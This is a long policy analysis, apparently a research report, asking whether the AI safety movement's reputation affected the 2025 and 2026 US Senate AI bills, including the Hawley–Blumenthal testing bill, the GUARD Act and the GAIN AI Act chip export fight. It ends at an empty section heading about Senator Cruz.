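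Humans First began inside the AI safety movement. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces it to a project of the Center for AI Safety and says early funding came from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 the group was still trying to unite left and right, and held a meeting in New York with Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, and Jeremy Ornstein, who became known through the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer said left and right work too differently for the original plan to succeed.

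The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile account, says that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First in California and set up a companion lobbying organisation two months later. It calls the group astroturf, a campaign that wealthy interests have disguised as a popular one. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, claims that the effective altruism movement spent $5.9 billion over six years and hired Republican lobbyists as "cover". That total is nearly six times the sum in Sacks's post, but it includes money for left-of-centre political causes, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI.

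Kremer answered that Moskovitz had given the Center for AI Safety nothing for several years, and that Humans First had taken no money from him and had separated from the centre before she joined. She said she joined because she was worried by stories of chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to commit crimes or suicide. Her reply doesn't contradict the account of the group's founding, but it weakens the claim that effective altruists control the group now. If she has the dates right, any of Moskovitz's money that reached Humans First must have come from funds the centre had left over.

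The group's later demands also suggest some independence. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reports on the "America First AI Policy" that the group published in October. Many effective altruists would welcome the policy's export controls, but its visa restrictions come from the populist right, which had already attacked the visas that technology companies use to hire foreign staff.

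### Allies in Washington and in the churches

Other groups make safety arguments to Republicans without a partisan label. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed S. 2938, presents itself as bipartisan. Its spokesman Chris MacKenzie told Woolf that members of both parties worry about their own jobs, families and children. He cited the 2025 Take It Down Act, which targets sexual deepfakes and had Melania Trump's endorsement, as proof that the parties can legislate together. The group's clearest known common cause with populist Republicans was opposing a moratorium on state AI laws, and Hawley seems to have needed little persuading.

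Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the "crux" on the right is humanity's place in the cosmos. Many evangelicals believe that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous. These beliefs give conservatives a reason to oppose superintelligence that is independent of effective altruism. Religious opinion is divided, however, and a group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted AI development to accelerate responsibly.

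Allen's case shows how the two groups meet. He had already written a book against transhumanism, with a foreword by Bannon, when he attended a conference in New Orleans in January 2026. According to The Dossier, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had invited him. The conference produced the common declaration on AI that Bannon and Beck signed. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Bannon was due to appear at an event with Bernie Sanders and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher.

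### Did the populists get there on their own?

Hawley seems to have his own reasons for backing these bills. The Kansas City Star's *Josh Hawley's solution to concerns about artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that he had favoured letting people sue technology companies since he entered the Senate in 2019. The AI LEAD Act and the bill on AI agents extend that idea. His guidelines for AI legislation, which The Washington Times described in June 2023, already covered privacy, children and foreign adversaries.

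The testing bill is harder to explain this way. In the Star's article, published on 29 June 2023, Hawley said that lawsuits generally work better than giving power to agencies, "who then get immediately captured by the industry". Ten weeks later he and Blumenthal proposed that a new oversight body license powerful AI models. In between, he heard Amodei, Bengio and Russell testify about catastrophic harm. The timing suggests that they changed his mind, but does not prove it. He may have accepted licensing so that he could work with a Democrat, and Sam Altman had already recommended it to the two senators in May.

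Hawley probably brought the distrust of technology companies, and safety researchers supplied much of the list of dangers. Even The Dossier concedes that the doubts Bannon and Beck express about AI may be genuine, and says that the people behind the coalition "didn't build these views. They harvested them." The conservative form of Humans First did not yet exist, so it cannot have prompted any of the 2025 bills. If safety groups reached Hawley before he introduced S. 2938, it was through hearings, published research or private meetings.

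Early drafts and staff emails would show which ideas came from outside, and calendars would show whether senators took a position before or after meeting a safety group. Without these records, the most useful evidence is demands that populists' own politics does not explain. Anger at Big Tech can explain a demand for inspections, but not a definition of scheming that nearly matches Apollo's. Disagreements are also useful evidence, such as Hawley's rejection of an antitrust exemption, which shows that he does not follow the safety movement when it wants companies to cooperate.

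If the populists acted independently, they didn't need the movement, so their bills are weak evidence about its reputation. If safety groups did persuade them, the history of Humans First supports the credit version, since the group's founders evidently thought the message would reach more conservatives if Kremer delivered it.

### One senator accounts for most of the bills

Senators introduced at least seven AI bills in 2025 that bear on this question: the testing bill, the GUARD Act, the AI LEAD Act, the CHAT Act, the whistleblower bill, the layoffs bill, and Hawley and Blumenthal's July bill on personal data and creative works. Only three Republicans lead them. Hawley is the leading Republican on five, and Grassley and Husted on one each. The count of five slightly overstates Hawley's role, because he "joined" Durbin in introducing the AI LEAD Act, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin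 Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). He also co-sponsored Grassley's bill.

Political scientists calculate the "effective number" of parties in a parliament by squaring each party's share of the seats, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. The same sum for the Republicans leading these bills is

1 ÷ [(5/7)² + (1/7)² + (1/7)²] = 49/27 ≈ 1.8.

The seven bills are therefore about as varied as bills from two equally active Republicans. The list is not exhaustive, but adding Jim Banks's bill on chip exports would raise that number only to about 2.3.

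Hawley's five bills count as only one sign of Republican opinion, because whatever makes him willing to regulate AI companies, whether faith, ambition or an old quarrel with Silicon Valley, probably lies behind all five. Axios notes his habit of breaking with his party and with Trump. At the September hearing, two of his Republican colleagues, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, stressed the need to keep up with China, but a third, Ashley Moody of Florida, asked about fraud, harm to children and the reporting of incidents.

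A second Republican co-sponsor on S. 2938, the testing bill, would be better evidence of the party's views than another bill from Hawley, because each co-sponsor makes a separate decision. Hawley was the only one of the 53 Republicans then in the Senate who was on the bill when he introduced it. When he launched the GUARD Act, the only other Republican on it was Katie Britt of Alabama, according to Hawley's office. More joined later, but they were endorsing a bill to protect children.

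## Has the doomer label been used against bipartisan bills, and did it work?

In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, used the "doomer" label against supporters of the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones for advanced chips. The Senate passed the measure a month later as part of its annual defence bill, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final version in December, after Nvidia and the White House had lobbied against it. The label probably mattered much less than the lobbying, because the White House's reported objections concerned trade strategy, not the AI safety movement.

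### What chip sellers would have had to do

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted the measure on 2 September 2025 for himself and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have made the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of advanced chips to all but certain listed countries (Congressional Record, 2025). Before selling such chips to China, or to any other country under a comprehensive American arms embargo, a company would have had to offer them to American buyers on the same terms. Those buyers would have had at least 15 business days to respond and could have bought all or part of the order. The same rule would have applied to sales to countries that host an embargoed country's military or intelligence bases.

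The seller also had to certify that no American was waiting for the chip or a comparable one, that it could not foresee the sale causing a backlog of American orders, and that it was not giving foreign buyers a better deal. The department would have had to refuse the licence without this certificate.

If Nvidia agreed to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese company, it would post the price and quantity on a government website. Within 15 business days, an American start-up might ask for 3,000 and a university for 1,000. Nvidia would have to serve both first, leaving 6,000. It still could not export those if another American customer was waiting for a comparable chip. This backlog rule was stricter than the right to buy first, and in a lasting shortage it would have almost banned such exports.

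The main factual dispute was whether such a shortage existed. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quotes Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, who said demand had exceeded supply for every Nvidia chip made since 2022, so any chip sold to China would otherwise have gone to another customer. Nvidia replied that selling the H20, a weaker chip it offered to China, did not affect its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund doubted this, because the H20 and Nvidia's other chips use the same components and factories. The analyst Paul Triolo suggested that long waits might simply be normal for advanced chips.

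If Nvidia was right that no shortage existed, it could have signed the certificate and kept most of its Chinese sales. The measure would have hurt Nvidia badly only if American customers did face a shortage, or if officials counted ordinary delivery times as a backlog.

Several policy analysts opposed the GAIN AI Act for reasons unrelated to the safety movement. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that it would restrict even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* expected it to weaken America's position. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) said that American buyers would get priority over all overseas buyers, but the 2 September text gave them priority only over buyers in embargoed countries and in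 countries that host embargoed countries' bases.

### Nvidia's attack and Banks's reply

Nvidia's best-known use of the label was slightly indirect. In a comment published on 4 September in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), the company said that the AI Diffusion Rule was "based on doomer science fiction" and that nobody should revive it. The rule was a sweeping set of Biden administration export controls that Trump's officials had scrapped within months of its release. Nvidia then accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" of trying to overturn Trump's own AI plan. Nvidia was inviting Republicans to see a Republican's amendment as the return of a Democratic policy.

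Five days later, The New York Times (2025) described a broader campaign in which Nvidia portrayed the proposed rules as left-wing paranoia spread by "doomers", shocking Republicans who supported the rules. The newspaper traced the label to effective altruism. David Sacks, who also opposed the measure, linked the two in a November post about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", though that post was about public distrust of AI, not chips.

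The charge had some basis, but it described only one part of a mixed coalition. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the measure, and a Horizon fellow had worked in Banks's office. Microsoft and Amazon also supported it, and they had an obvious commercial reason to want priority access to Nvidia's chips. Tom Cotton of Arkansas, a Republican co-sponsor, has long opposed China.

Banks responded by promoting his proposal as a way to beat China in the AI race (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025). On Steve Bannon's podcast, he called it an "America First amendment" and said he did not see how anybody could oppose it. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*, he cast suspicion on Nvidia for opposing it.

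Safety groups used the same language. McGrail described the measure as "America First, for AI". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the group's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that in the Senate it was "a badge of honor to put the U.S. first". His group had also written to senators jointly with American Compass, a conservative think tank. This fits the credit version of the toxicity claim fairly well, since the safety groups were helping a policy succeed on someone else's terms. But they did so openly, and Banks's side does not seem to have minded.

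The attack did not drive Republican sponsors away. Banks was the only Republican on the 2 September amendment. The Daily Caller News Foundation later listed Cotton and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania as co-sponsors, along with Warren and two other Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons. Senators introduced the measure as a separate bill in early November, two months after Nvidia's comment, and a bipartisan group did the same in the House.

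### How Congress dropped the measure

In September, Sacks was already pressing Senate Republicans to remove the measure. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the administration feared it would undermine plans to flood world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals over sales to China. Transformer adds that Sacks wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, nevertheless included the text in his package of changes to the defence bill.

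The Senate passed the defence bill on 9 October with the measure included. In *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren welcomed this as a way to keep small businesses and start-ups from waiting behind "China's tech giants". The House version did not contain the measure, so negotiators had to choose between the two texts.

Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported on 20 November that White House officials were urging members of Congress to reject the measure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Washington in early December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported on 3 December that lawmakers had kept the measure out of the final defence bill. The Senate approved that bill on 17 December, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means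 for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

Nvidia had plenty of reason to fight the measure whoever supported it. The New York Times estimated that the company could make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence, puts Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying in 2025 at $4.97 million. Compared with the sales at stake, that is

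$4.97 million ÷ $50 billion ≈ 0.0001,

or about one cent for every $100. The lobbying also covered subjects such as energy and chip design, so the amount Nvidia spent on this measure was smaller still.

### What the label can and cannot explain

The label did not work in the Senate. Senators had a month to read about "doomers" before they passed the defence bill with the measure still in it. Sacks's early lobbying also failed there, so neither the label nor his opposition alone can explain what happened in December. After October, the decision moved from the Senate to a small group of negotiators. One chamber had never adopted the measure, and the White House was now lobbying members of Congress more widely.

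The gatekeepers' reported reasons for opposing the measure were about chip sales, not the AI safety movement. The case therefore gives less support than it appears to for the gatekeeper version of the toxicity claim, in which the movement's name matters only to the few people who can stop a bill. An administration that wanted China to buy American chips would have opposed the measure even if no effective altruist had supported it. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprint of the full Bloomberg story, mentions AI safety advocates among the measure's supporters but does not suggest that their involvement led to its defeat.

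The label may still have given Republicans cover for siding with Nvidia. A Republican who did so risked looking soft on China, and would have been more comfortable saying he was resisting left-wing alarmists. No lawmaker is known to have given that explanation, but the important conversations were private. Fortune (2025) reported that most Republican senators who attended a closed-door meeting with Huang declined to discuss it. Mike Rounds of South Dakota described only a "general discussion" about AI.

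Any private pressure may also have been unrelated to the label. None of the leading AI developers had taken a formal public position on the measure when Transformer examined the dispute. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought they feared Nvidia, which could "move you to the back of the line" for chips. He was campaigning for the measure, so his explanation warrants some caution, but a supplier with that much power would have little need to use the label to pressure developers.

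Export controls are also easy for Republicans to defend. Banks could answer the label by pointing to China, a reply his voters would immediately understand. A senator defending tests for scheming or loss of control has no equally simple reply. Republicans' continued support for the GAIN AI Act is therefore only modest evidence that they would stand by S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, if a company attacked it the same way.

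### Chip limits returned in 2026

Opponents of the next chip bill relied on different accusations. In January 2026, about a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act within a few days of one another. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Model Republic suspected a coordinated campaign, possibly with money from technology companies, because the posts were so similar, though similar wording does not prove who paid. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, several posts claimed the bill would help China or "greenlight" chip sales to it. If someone did organise the posts, they evidently thought fear of China would move conservatives more than fear of doomers.

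The posts did not stop Congress from acting. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bipartisan bill on 21 January to give Congress oversight of AI chip exports and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that in February Warren announced plans for a chip bill with Banks just after meeting Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had also met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee that day. Amodei's visit gave opponents an unusually good excuse to revive the doomer label.

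The late-2026 push went much further than the GAIN AI Act had. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip measures to the new defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. House and Senate leaders had already approved the measures, but Congress still had to pass the bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks now champions, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version that would make it permanent. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

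Nvidia's position had collapsed in the meantime. In late October the press reported that American intelligence officials believed an executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. The executive's former company was a major Nvidia customer. Huang resigned in November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang told senators he had not seen "clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". When Huang said at the hearing that the best chips should go to American companies, Banks asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details.

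The remaining public opposition was on business grounds. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, asked Congress to leave the limits out to avoid harming the American chip industry.

Comparing the two years gives evidence against the claim that the movement's toxic reputation hurts the policies it supports. Banks was again a leading sponsor, and Amodei, whom Trump's allies link to effective altruism, again favoured export controls. Trump's allies had spent September attacking the movement more fiercely than Nvidia ever did, yet the chip limits advanced. By then Nvidia had lost much of its credibility, and the new ban was closer to Trump's own policy than the GAIN AI Act had been, since he had said repeatedly that China should not have Blackwell chips. These two changes explain the different outcomes better than the movement's reputation, which had, if anything, become worse.

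### Critics of the testing and chatbot bills mostly argue about other things

S. 2938 refers to superintelligence and existential threats, so it should attract the doomer label more easily than a bill about chip orders. But the best-known critics of S. 2938 and the GUARD Act mainly object to other things.

| Critic | Bill | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | S. 2938 | Federal power to delay or block models |
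| Patrick Coyle | S. 2938 | Growth of federal regulation |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Blackburn's draft, with a similar testing programme | Theft of model weights, cost, duplication |
| EFF | GUARD Act | Free speech, privacy, an unclear definition |
| ITIF | GUARD Act | Parents' authority, intrusive age checks |

None of the five relies mainly on a connection with effective altruism or on the word "doomer", though any of them might have used it in passing. None relies mainly on competition with China either, an argument RedState did use against Hawley's later bill on AI agents.

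Five critics are too few to show that the label is rare. Suppose that 45% of all critics used it. The chance that five critics picked at random would all avoid it is

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty. These five are not a random sample either. They publish detailed arguments, whereas people who want to smear a bill are more likely to do it in social media posts or private memos. Two of the five are also not independent, since Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation.

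Opponents have used the movement's name most freely against bills and groups with open ties to it, such as the Center for AI Policy's model bill, California's SB 1047 and Humans First. Hawley's press release for S. 2938 named no outside supporters, so critics had less to attack.

Critics of S. 2938 may also not have needed the label yet. Nvidia began its campaign when the GAIN AI Act was about to enter a defence bill that Congress passes every year, with billions of dollars of sales at risk. S. 2938 was still in committee with no vote scheduled, so a company had little reason to spend money and risk goodwill on smearing it.

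## How far did the 2025 bills get, and who held them up?

None of the bills is known to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, 22–0 on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate is not known to have voted on it. S. 2938, the testing bill from the same two sponsors, apparently never left the Commerce Committee. That committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, is not known to have cited the safety movement as a reason for leaving the bill off the agenda.

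### Where each bill stood

The table lists the 2025 bills in order of introduction. Any senators named are those who led the bill at the start.

| Bill | Senate committee | Senators behind it | Last known action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Grassley (R), with others from both parties | Referral, May 2025 | No committee vote known |
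| Bill on personal data and creative works | Judiciary | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Referral, July 2025 | No committee vote known |
| GAIN AI Act | Armed Services, in the defence bill | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Negotiators removed it, December 2025 | Dropped, with newer chip limits pending |
| CHAT Act | Commerce | Husted (R) | Referral, September 2025 | No committee vote known |
| AI LEAD Act | Judiciary | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Referral, September 2025 | No committee vote known |
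| S. 2938 (testing) | Commerce | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | Referral, 29 September 2025 | No committee vote known |
| GUARD Act | Judiciary | 20 senators, 7 of them Republicans | Placed on the Senate calendar, 11 May 2026 | No floor vote known |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Referral, November 2025 | No committee vote known |

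Only the GAIN AI Act passed the Senate, as part of the annual defence bill. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that at the end of September Cruz said his own law against sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, was the only major AI bill to become law in this Congress.

### The testing bill in the Commerce Committee

S. 2938 started at a disadvantage because neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on the Commerce Committee. They could not raise the bill at the committee's meetings, offer it as an amendment there or trade votes on other committee business for a hearing.

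In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a member of the committee, became the second Republican to back the bill. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), a post on the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, suggested that, as a subcommittee chair, she might have enough influence to get the bill considered. The post also warned that opposition from the AI industry might stop it.

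Besides adding her name, Blackburn included her own version of S. 2938's testing programme in her draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, also from March. So a Republican who was trying to write her party's main AI law, and who named it after the president, saw no harm in borrowing from the most safety-minded of the 2025 proposals.

But Blackburn was a poor choice of ally for winning over Cruz. According to Raw Story, the two had been feuding since 2025, when a deal to stop states from regulating AI for five years collapsed. In the summer of 2026, Blackburn was promoting a broad package on children's online safety and pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

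U.S. Senate records from June 2026 show no action on S. 2938 since its referral. Blackburn was still the only one of the committee's 28 members to have joined it. The other 14 Republicans had not, and neither had any of the 13 Democrats. The toxicity claim is mainly about Republicans, but a Republican aversion to effective altruism cannot be the whole explanation when no Democrats on the committee joined either. Perhaps senators don't sign bills that they don't expect to move.

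### The letter of September 2026

In mid-September 2026, almost a year after introducing S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. According to Solender, they argued that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

Writing to the leaders was a sensible way to bypass the committee. Senate rules allow a senator to reintroduce a bill and have it placed directly on the calendar, so Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, could have scheduled a vote without Cruz's help. But he would have had to use floor time on a bill that needed 60 votes and had three known supporters.

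The House also seemed unlikely to act. Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that it would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November election. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The same week, Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. No subsequent vote on S. 2938 is known.

The senators sent their letter at a good time, just after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had gone public with fears that their products threatened human existence, and while members of both parties were promoting AI bills. If Hawley had thought that association with such people would hurt S. 2938, he would have had reason to keep quiet about it then, but he asked for a vote. The letter is some evidence against the policy version of the toxicity claim, although the senators based their case on hacking incidents and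 not on the employees' warnings.

### The GUARD Act after its unanimous vote

The GUARD Act spent six months in committee. It gained sponsors steadily, and by March 2026 the tracking site BillTrack50 listed 16, six of them Republicans. Five of the 16 sat on the Judiciary Committee: Hawley, Blumenthal, Katie Britt, Mike Lee and the Vermont Democrat Peter Welch.

The 22–0 vote somewhat overstates the agreement. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill but had "questions and concerns" about the security of the data that age checks would collect. Cruz, who is also on the Judiciary Committee, voted for it but said it needed more revision. He had introduced his rival CHATBOT Act earlier that week.

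Charles Grassley, the committee's chair, sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May. According to U.S. Senate records, it became number 406 on the Senate's calendar, which lists measures that are ready for the floor but does not guarantee them a vote.

In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley demanded that Thune bring the bill to the floor immediately and threatened to force the issue. He is not known to have asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent.

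Cruz's objection to Blackburn's NO FAKES Act suggests why Hawley might have held back. The bill would let people sue over AI-generated copies of their voice or likeness. Cruz voted for it in committee in the summer of 2026, but when Blackburn asked for unanimous consent on 30 September, he objected on the floor, saying that it might cover satire or the AI-generated videos that Trump shares. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", according to Raw Story. Cruz had also voted for the GUARD Act while asking for changes, so Hawley had good reason to expect him to object to that bill too.

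Thune is the person most directly responsible for the GUARD Act's delay because he controlled the timetable, but he did not necessarily oppose the bill. A single objection would have forced him to spend days on it, and he also needed those days for nominations, spending bills and other business.

### Rival bills on children and chatbots

The House version of the GUARD Act went to two committees on 30 April. In June the office of its Republican sponsor, Blake Moore, was still trying to get a markup, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026).

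On 29 June the House passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety measures for children, by 267 votes to 117. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the package would restrict disappearing messages for minors, require age checks on pornography sites, and make chatbots disclose that they are AI. The chatbot rule overlaps with the GUARD Act, but PYMNTS does not mention a ban on AI companions.

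The House used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. With 384 members voting, the threshold was

384 × 2/3 = 256 votes,

so the package passed with 11 to spare. That is a comfortable majority, but not the near-unanimity that the subject of children produced in the Judiciary Committee.

Blumenthal, the GUARD Act's lead Democrat, urged the House to reject the package. He and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, objected to its version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The House had removed the Senate version's "duty of care", which would require platforms to design their products with children's safety in mind. A coalition of 44 state attorneys general feared the package would also limit states' power to protect children, although the package's supporters said states could still adopt stronger rules.

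In August a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with the House package, which several senators had called "toothless". The committee was probably Commerce, which handles KOSA. If so, Cruz was willing to schedule bills regulating technology companies, at least when they concerned children.

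John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed another chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Husted and Andy Kim proposed another in July. With the GUARD Act and the bill by Cruz and Brian Schatz, this made four bipartisan Senate bills on children and chatbots in nine months.

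The competing bills show how popular the subject was, but they probably slowed the GUARD Act. A senator who wanted to protect children from chatbots but considered a ban too strict could support the version that lets parents decide. The dispute over pre-emption added to the delay. Many Senate Republicans wanted any final package to override state AI laws, and the House had left that out. Leaders often hold back a popular bill so that they can combine it with an unpopular measure. Nobody is known to have said that this happened to the GUARD Act, but it would explain the delay even if the leaders had nothing against the bill.

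### Most bills stall

The Senate's own numbering gives a rough idea of how many bills get as far as the GUARD Act did. The Senate numbers bills in the order in which senators introduce them, and it numbers entries on its calendar in the order in which they arrive. The GUARD Act became calendar number 406 on 11 May 2026. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Curtis unveiled six weeks later, was S. 4855. Dividing one by the other gives

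406 ÷ 4,855 ≈ 8%.

The estimate is rough. Some of those 4,855 bills were introduced after 11 May, which lowers the figure, and the calendar includes measures that did not come from a Senate committee, which raises it. The ASCEND Act, for example, came from the House and took number 344. A reasonable guess is that no more than about one Senate bill in ten had reached the calendar by 11 May.

Far fewer become law. In the previous Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, members introduced about 16,000 bills and enacted 274 laws:

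274 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 1.7%.

This slightly understates the bills' success, because Congress often copies one bill's text into another, as it nearly did with the GAIN AI Act.

With odds like these, S. 2938's failure to leave committee says little about why it failed. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that the movement's name is fatal to any bill connected with it. If it is fatal, S. 2938 was certain to stall. If it is not, the bill still had a 90% chance of stalling, like any other. Once the bill has stalled, the reader should put the chance that the name is fatal at

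0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%.

The stall has moved the estimate by only three percentage points. The effect would be larger if S. 2938 had been more likely to succeed. With an even chance of leaving committee, for example, the same calculation would give 67%. Bipartisan bills do have better prospects than average, but nothing about this one justifies odds that high. It had three sponsors, one of them on the committee, and it would have imposed new duties on some of the country's richest companies.

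A bill can fail even with overwhelming support. The Senate approved KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it did not become law. In 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to protect households from the energy costs of data centres. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that it then won only 57 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Democrats called the bill toothless because it was voluntary, and the safety movement's reputation played no part in its defeat.

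### Why the chatbot bill moved and the testing bill did not

The two bills had the same lead sponsors, appeared a month apart and faced the same Senate. Hawley's ambitions, his quarrels with his party and his dislike of technology companies cannot explain the difference, since they applied to both bills.

The bills' subjects explain much of the difference in progress between the GUARD Act and S. 2938. Bereaved parents watched the Judiciary Committee vote on the GUARD Act, so any senator who opposed it would have had to do so in front of them. S. 2938 had no comparable audience. The dangers it addressed were mostly in the future until the summer of 2026, and few voters could have said what a frontier model was. The number of rival chatbot bills also suggests that senators saw something to gain from the subject, regardless of who had raised it first.

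The choice of committee mattered too. Hawley and Blumenthal sat on Judiciary and had three other sponsors there by March. Its chair, Grassley, had introduced the AI whistleblower bill. On Commerce, S. 2938 had one sponsor, and the chair had tried to limit state regulation of AI. But a friendly committee was not enough to secure a vote. Hawley was also a leading sponsor of the AI LEAD Act and the bill on personal data and creative works, which both went to Judiciary, and neither is known to have had a vote there.

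The effects of committee and subject are also hard to separate, because the Senate assigns bills to committees by subject. The GUARD Act creates federal crimes, which Judiciary handles, whereas S. 2938 regulates the sale of a commercial product. Hawley's 2026 bill on AI agents may help to separate the two effects. It addresses dangers closer to those in S. 2938, but would normally go to Judiciary because it would extend a criminal law against hacking. If Judiciary approved it quickly, the choice of committee would look more important than it does now.

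Lobbying explains the delays less well, because the industry campaigned openly against the GUARD Act, the bill that advanced. The Software and Information Industry Association urged the Judiciary Committee to reject it over privacy, free speech and innovation, Newsmax reports. NetChoice, which represents large online companies, warned that it could lead to mass collection of sensitive personal data, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026). Hawley told Fox News that the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". He had an interest in making his victory sound difficult, but the two associations' objections support his account. The campaign won no votes, though it may have helped to narrow the bill.

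Lobbying could still have stopped S. 2938, because companies need much less influence to keep a bill off an agenda than to defeat it in a public vote. They would have had to persuade only Cruz, who may already have been unwilling to put the bill on the agenda. Chemical Facility Security News expected industry opposition to be an obstacle but named no company that had lobbied against the bill.

White House opposition better explains why S. 2938 did worse than the GUARD Act, though it cannot explain why the GUARD Act also stalled. Trump's AI policy had favoured fewer rules since before S. 2938 was introduced, and by September 2026 he was publicly rejecting the danger the bill was meant to address. He is not known to have attacked the GUARD Act. A Republican chair could therefore approve the GUARD Act's chatbot rules without defying the president, but not S. 2938's compulsory testing programme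 for the leading AI companies.

Trump's remarks more likely show that he rejected the idea of an AI takeover than that the movement's bad reputation stopped the bill. If he thinks a takeover is a hoax, he would oppose a bill against it even if the people warning of one had an excellent reputation. But he may have concluded that the danger was a hoax because he disliked the people describing it. His advisers' attacks on effective altruism that month make this plausible, though they came a year after S. 2938 reached the Commerce Committee.

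### Did Cruz hold the movement's name against the bill?

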